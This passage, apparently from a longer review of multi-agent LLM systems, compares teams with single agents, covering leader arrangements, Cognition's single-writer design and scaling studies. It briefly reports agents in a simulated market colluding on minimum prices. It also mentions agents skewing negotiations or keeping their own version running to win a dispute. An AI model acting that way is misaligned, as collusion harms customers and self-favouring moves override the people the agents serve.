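Stating a ranking does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions, varying only how the instructions arrived. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first between 72 and 95 percent of the time. A policy at the start of the developer's standing instructions lost most conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them in OpenAI's gpt-oss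 when it took effect. The harness can enforce a few priorities itself, such as a shared budget limit, but it cannot judge whether a paragraph about risk is worth the space.

A leader can handle conflicts that nobody foresaw, but this requires an extra agent, reports to keep it informed, and a standard for its decisions. A single agent that serves everyone also needs a standard, because having all the requests in one context is not enough to determine whose matters most. Without an explicit rule, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

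Negotiation is the most widely available method because agents can do it without a superior. But it takes messages and time, and a skilful negotiator can skew the terms in its own favour, as the Rust agent did. The agreement may also harm people who had no part in it, such as customers when sellers collude on prices. In one of Anthropic's simulated markets, three to eight agents sold the same goods, and each had to maximise its own profit. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched one another's prices through the public listings when they had no channel.

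A human can change the agents' instructions, which no agent can properly do for itself. But asking a human is the slowest method, and a person asked about every small disagreement will soon have no time for the important ones. Agents therefore need a safe state in which to wait. If an agent keeps its own version running while it waits, it settles the dispute in its own favour. The three agents with different languages could instead have restored the working Python program, stopped making changes and asked their users which language they wanted.

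### When the decider is wrong or absent

If a leader prioritizes the work badly, every agent that follows it adds to the mistake. In the hardest release scenario, teams with an unguided leader achieved less than teams without a leader. When a leader only advises, the other agents can undermine its good decisions and work around its bad ones, and giving it sole control prevents both.

A wrong rule causes the same mistake every time it applies, although people can read and correct it. A leader's decision is easier to correct if the leader records its reasons and the request it turned down. Agents also need a way to object without arguing forever. In some of the token budget tests, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to follow the leader's decision and reopen it only when they had new facts. Adding this rule and another that released unused reserves to the instruction to rank by value changed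 the average score by less than one percentage point, so the rules neither hurt the teams' performance nor measurably improved it.

Whoever is meant to decide can also disappear, as the only scout in Tambe's helicopter company did while the others waited for its message. Developers can set a time limit for decisions and a default that applies when the time runs out, such as leaving the program unchanged. The default favours whoever benefits from delay, so it works best when waiting does little harm. An urgent patient at a full clinic, for example, cannot wait for someone to settle who has priority.

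Agents that belong to different people or companies may have nobody who can decide for all of them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. One platform's choice of leader or order of priority would not bind another platform's agents.

The operator of a shared service can still set conditions for using it. A food ordering service could refuse any agent's order until that agent has read its messages, without deciding which user's wishes matter most. This rule ensures only that the agent has the request in its context. In the group orders, agents that had the request in context when they placed the order honoured it in only 56 to 68 percent of runs.

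## One agent against a team with the same budget

Teams need leaders, quotas and rules about messages because no member sees everything. A single agent has every request, file and earlier decision in one context, and no other agent can overwrite its work. In CooperBench's first tests, one agent building both features succeeded more often than two agents using the same model. Some developers conclude that teams are rarely worth building. To test this view fairly, the single agent must have as much computation as the team, but it did not in Anthropic's test of its research system.

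### Cognition's argument

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took this position in co-founder Walden Yan's June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The essay's two principles, quoted in *Context Engineering* (2025), are that agents should share their full histories rather than individual messages, and that "actions carry implicit decisions", which lead to bad results when they conflict.

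Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, the first agent might produce scenery that looks like a Mario game while the second draws a bird from a different game. This can happen even if both agents follow their instructions, because drawing a bird involves choices about style, size and movement that the instructions may not mention, and each agent makes these choices alone.

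Giving both agents the lead's full history prevents misunderstandings about the task, but agents working in parallel still can't see each other's choices. Yan therefore preferred to do the parts in sequence, so that the second agent starts with a record of everything the first one did. On a long task, this history eventually becomes too long for one context, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out what later steps need. timkellogg.me's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025) objects that a system with such a model is already a multi-agent system. The compressing model can lose a detail, as a worker's handoff can, but it does not add competing decisions about the code.

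Yan made an exception for helpers that only read, such as an agent that finds a file and reports where it is. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* makes the same distinction and notes that the parallel agents in Anthropic's research system mostly read. Reading in parallel is safer than writing in parallel, but it can still go wrong, as the missed contradictions in the legal documents showed.

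### What Cognition built afterwards

Yan published a follow-up in April 2026. Cognition's summary was that by then "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the main example, a reviewer that examines each change Devin proposes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, and Cognition classes 58 percent of them as severe.

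Cognition deliberately withholds the writer's history from the reviewer, which departs from the first principle of 2025. It argues that models make worse decisions in long contexts, and that a reviewer without the user's instructions is freer to question them, for example when the user has asked for something insecure. The writer still has the history and decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. The figures show that the reviews find real bugs, but not that they find more than the writer would with the same extra budget.

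Cognition also sells a team of agents with a lead. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced a coordinator that divides a large task among Devins on separate machines, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. These Devins write code at the same time, so the rule of one writer now applies to each piece rather than to the whole project. *What is MultiDevin?* describes an earlier feature that did something similar for backlogs of small tasks and merged only the changes from workers that had succeeded.

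In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 interview with Yan, Cognition says that letting Devins message and create one another at will led to chaos, and that one manager with isolated workers remained the most practical arrangement. The company also had "surprising success" with a single long-running Devin, which rebuilt a Windows-like operating system. These are a company's impressions of its own product rather than measurements. Workers also need a way to report discoveries that should change what the other workers are doing. ZenML lists this as an unsolved problem, and Cursor's browser project had it too.

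### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the case for one agent mathematically. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* a message that some agent has written from *C*. An agent that has *C* can match any method for predicting *Y* from *M* by writing *M* itself and then applying that method. The lowest error rate achievable with *C* is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable with *M*. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, the result that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe.

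In the pump company example, a lead that has read the annual filing can do everything a lead with only the finance worker's handoff can do, and may also notice the second revenue figure, which the handoff left out.

The proof assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of *C*, but real models often overlook things in long contexts. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing *C* with a degraded version. A good message written from the original *C* may then contain more useful information than the degraded version, so a team can outperform the single agent. The proof also assumes that *M* comes from *C* alone, which is false if another agent has read something the single agent cannot see. Tran and Kiela present the argument as one about fixed budgets, but the inequality has no term for a budget, and an agent that imitates a whole team in this way has to do all the team's work.

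Their experiment did fix the budget, by limiting *thinking tokens*, which are those used for intermediate reasoning but not for prompts or final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget, while each team had to divide it among its members. The experiment tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the designer of a building studied. The five kinds of team included a chain of workers that each did one step and a pair of agents that criticised each other's answers.

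With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent was right 39.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 38.0 percent for the debating pair and 37.6 percent for the chain. At this and every larger budget, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. With only 100 tokens, it did worse than most of the teams, but Tran and Kiela consider that too few for useful reasoning. At budgets of 500 tokens or more, then, teams gained nothing over a single agent, though the results don't show that they did much worse.

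Even this comparison was not perfectly equal, because a single Gemini 2.5 agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its budget, while a team produced more by calling the model several times. Asking the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering made it reason longer and mostly improved Gemini's accuracy. Some of the advantage reported elsewhere for teams may therefore come from extra calls rather than from dividing the work.

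### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Short questions do not test whether agents can work together over many steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks that require repeated use of tools. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five arrangements:

- one agent;
- *independent* agents, whose answers the system joins without comparing them;
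- a *centralized* team, in which a lead directs the workers;
- a *decentralized* team, in which equal agents debate;
- a *hybrid* team, which has a lead and also lets workers message one another.

Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The table shows average success rates.

| Benchmark | One agent | Centralized team | Best team reported |
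|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

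Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, but results ranged from 80.8 percent better to 70.0 percent worse. The financial questions were easy to divide. One worker could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the lead combined their findings. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and covered less of it.

PlanCraft's tasks consist of a few steps that depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. The messages between them used up budget that the agents needed for planning.

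Kim and colleagues gave all arrangements the same maximum total number of steps, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Other figures in the paper suggest that token use was less equal. The single agent and the centralized team had almost the same overall success rate (46.6 and 46.3 percent), but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the per-token measure includes messages and instructions as well as reasoning.

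If so, the teams' losses are stronger evidence against teams, and their gain in finance is weaker evidence for them. A single agent that succeeds 34.9 percent of the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 72 percent of the time, if the attempts were independent and there was a way to recognise a correct answer. The centralized team reached 63.1 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because the same hard tasks tend to fail every time, so the single agent's actual rate would be lower than 72 percent.

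### A threshold near 45 percent

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, emphasises a single agent's success rate as a predictor of whether a team helps. If one agent already succeeds on more than about 45 percent of the tasks, adding agents is unlikely to improve the result.

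The threshold comes from an equation fitted to the 260 combinations. In standardised units, the estimated effect of a larger team is 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17 standard deviations above its average, or a success rate of about 45 percent. A larger team tends to help below this rate and do harm above it. The estimate of 0.040 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the true threshold could be somewhat higher or lower.

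Kim and colleagues checked the threshold on eight models, using SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 cases (94 percent). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the final equation was itself fitted to data that included both benchmarks. Each score also came from only 20 tasks. If a single agent gets lucky, its score may rise above the threshold, and the team will look worse by comparison. Chance alone would therefore produce some agreement with the rule.

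Being below the threshold also doesn't reliably predict how much a team will help. Single agents had success rates of 34.9 percent on Finance Agent and 34.4 percent on Terminal-Bench, but a centralized team raised the rate by 81 percent on Finance Agent and lowered it by 19 percent on Terminal-Bench. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to matter at least as much as a single agent's success rate.

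The full equation, which has 20 parameters, explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler equation that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full equation picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out combinations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. But those combinations came from benchmarks already used in the fit, and predicting success rates on a new benchmark was difficult. The journal version describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement rather than a universal principle.

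### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also examined how mistakes spread in each arrangement. They used token counts to estimate how much extra work a team's coordination failures cause, and they call this measure the *error amplification* factor. A single agent's factor is set at 1. The table compares the factor with two types of error.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Omitted context | Coordination failure |
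|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% | does not apply |
| Independent | 17.2 | 24.1% | 0% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | not reported | 12.4% |

Teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, so an amplification of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents had the highest factor because the system joined their answers without first comparing them, so every mistake went into the result. A simple vote might have removed some of these mistakes.

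A lead agent that checked the workers' results cut errors of omission to well below the single agent's level. When workers could also message each other directly, other failures appeared, such as misread messages and conflicts over who had which task. The amplification factor alone did not predict how well an arrangement performed, but it was associated with larger losses on tasks that single agents already did well.

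Kim and colleagues based their error analysis on an earlier classification by Cemri and colleagues, which lists 14 ways that teams of language models fail, in three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. Only misalignment requires more than one agent. A single agent can also receive unclear instructions or stop before checking its work, so not every team failure is a reason to replace the team with one agent.

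### Long tasks and forgotten goals

In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a single agent works for a long time. They had another language model label the steps in 193 runs of command-line tasks. Checking made up at most 14 percent of an agent's output and mostly came near the end, when little time remained for corrections. The success rate was 36 percent in the third of runs with the least checking and 74 percent in the third with the most. This does not prove that checking caused the successes, because agents that are close to a solution may have more to check.

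The agents' contexts also filled with material they no longer needed. Over a run, the number of earlier steps grew from about five to about 30, but the number relevant to the current step grew only from 1.4 to 3.0. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single agent in this kind of degraded context.

But dividing the work was not enough. Shen and colleagues tested six common team designs on the same tasks, and the agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent. Nearly all of the off-track steps repeated something an agent had already tried. Between 4 and 30 percent of messages were irrelevant to their receivers, and the rates were highest in the designs that compressed messages most. Workers also lacked background when they started, and their tool calls failed up to 2.3 times as often in their first two steps as in later ones.

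The researchers' own system, GAD, starts with one agent and creates others only when an agent finds that its task needs dividing. Every agent keeps the user's original instruction in its context, along with its goal and the conditions its result must meet. When an agent divides a task, it also states which parts depend on the results of others. The software uses these dependencies to decide when each agent starts and what information it receives. It then has each result checked against its conditions, and the combined result checked against the original instruction.

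GAD did better than the systems it was tested against on two benchmarks of difficult command-line and programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. It also used fewer tokens than the other teams on tasks that both had solved, but this does not show that it uses fewer tokens than a single agent. GAD combines several changes, and some of them, such as keeping the original instruction in view or checking earlier, could also help a single agent.

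### Robots that share a floor

*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) reports the clearest advantage in speed. Agents planned routes for robots that must not collide, with each agent responsible for three robots. An agent that considers only its own robots can find short routes for them and still send one into the path of another agent's robot. Rejecting the plan would prevent the collision but give the agent no indication of which route to try instead.

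The researchers therefore add a *correction* to each agent's goal. Once a checking program has reported that two robots collide, the agents take that collision into account when they compare possible routes. Planning proceeds in rounds:

1. All agents start from the same shared plan and search for better routes for their own robots.
2. The checking program measures how much each proposal would improve the shared plan by itself.
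3. A coordinator accepts the group of proposals with the largest total improvement, choosing only among groups whose members cannot interfere with one another.

Suppose three proposals would improve the plan by 4, 3 and 2 points, and the first could interfere with the other two. The coordinator accepts the second and third, for a total of 5 points, and the agent that made the first proposal has to search again from the new plan.

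Ilin and Richtárik prove that, if the corrections are exact, each round of this process closes on average at least *qμ*/*κ* of the remaining distance to the best plan. Here *q* is the share of the available improvement that each agent finds in its search, and *μ* is the combined size of the best improvements that agents could make separately, as a share of the remaining distance. *κ* is the number of groups needed to keep interfering agents apart. In the experiments, *q* was about two-thirds and *μ* was at least 0.43. For three agents that can all interfere with one another, *κ* is 3, so the guaranteed average progress is nearly a tenth of the remaining distance per round. With inexact corrections, progress may stop before the team reaches the best plan.

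With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, a team of three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and they were better than the plans of a single agent that controlled all the robots. Without the corrections, the same team rarely avoided collisions. On a larger task, the median search time for a team of six was about half that of a single agent. The researchers also let the coordinator combine proposals that might interfere, as long as the checking program confirmed that the combination was better. This cut the team's search time by about 30 percent.

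The comparison did not hold budgets equal. Ilin and Richtárik expect a team to use a larger total budget, and compare it to a construction crew that finishes a building one builder could complete only slowly or not at all. Part of the gain in quality may also come from the smaller tasks rather than from the team, since one agent could plan for three robots at a time, one group after another, though it would lose the speed of working in parallel.

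The method also needs a program that can score any complete plan exactly, but most reports and many programs have no exact score. The method can get stuck when two agents must change their parts together to make progress. This is common in programming, where changing an interface shared by two pieces of software on only one side breaks both.

### When the comparison turns

Anthropic's 2025 list of work that suits teams, quoted in Arize community's *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, includes parallel work, jobs with more information than one context can hold, and jobs with many complex tools. The evidence on tools is mixed. Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination adds more overhead when tasks involve many tools. But their equation can also be read as favoring teams, because efficiency, which is highest for single agents, helped less as the number of tools increased.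 On Workbench, which had the most tools, a decentralized team did slightly better than one agent.

The amount of information matters mainly when one agent uses it badly. Every document may fit in the agent's context, but with so much irrelevant material there, the agent can still overlook what it needs. Dividing the documents then helps only if each part of the work needs a small share of them. An agent that has to compare two distant documents needs both. In the legal review, teams did better when the lead could open the documents itself.

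Speed is a reason to use a team when the work is urgent and its parts can be done at the same time. Someone who needs a security flaw repaired within the hour may gladly pay three times as much to have it done in half the time, but has no reason to pay extra for a job that runs overnight. A team can't speed up sequential tasks such as PlanCraft's, because each step can't start until the previous one has finished.

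Separate access to information is the only condition that a better model cannot remove. A hospital and an insurer may each have records they are not allowed to hand over, so no single agent can read both. Tran and Kiela's proof does not apply here, because the insurer's agent can send information that the hospital's agent could not have worked out from its own records. The agents have to collaborate even if one agent with all the records would be faster and cheaper.
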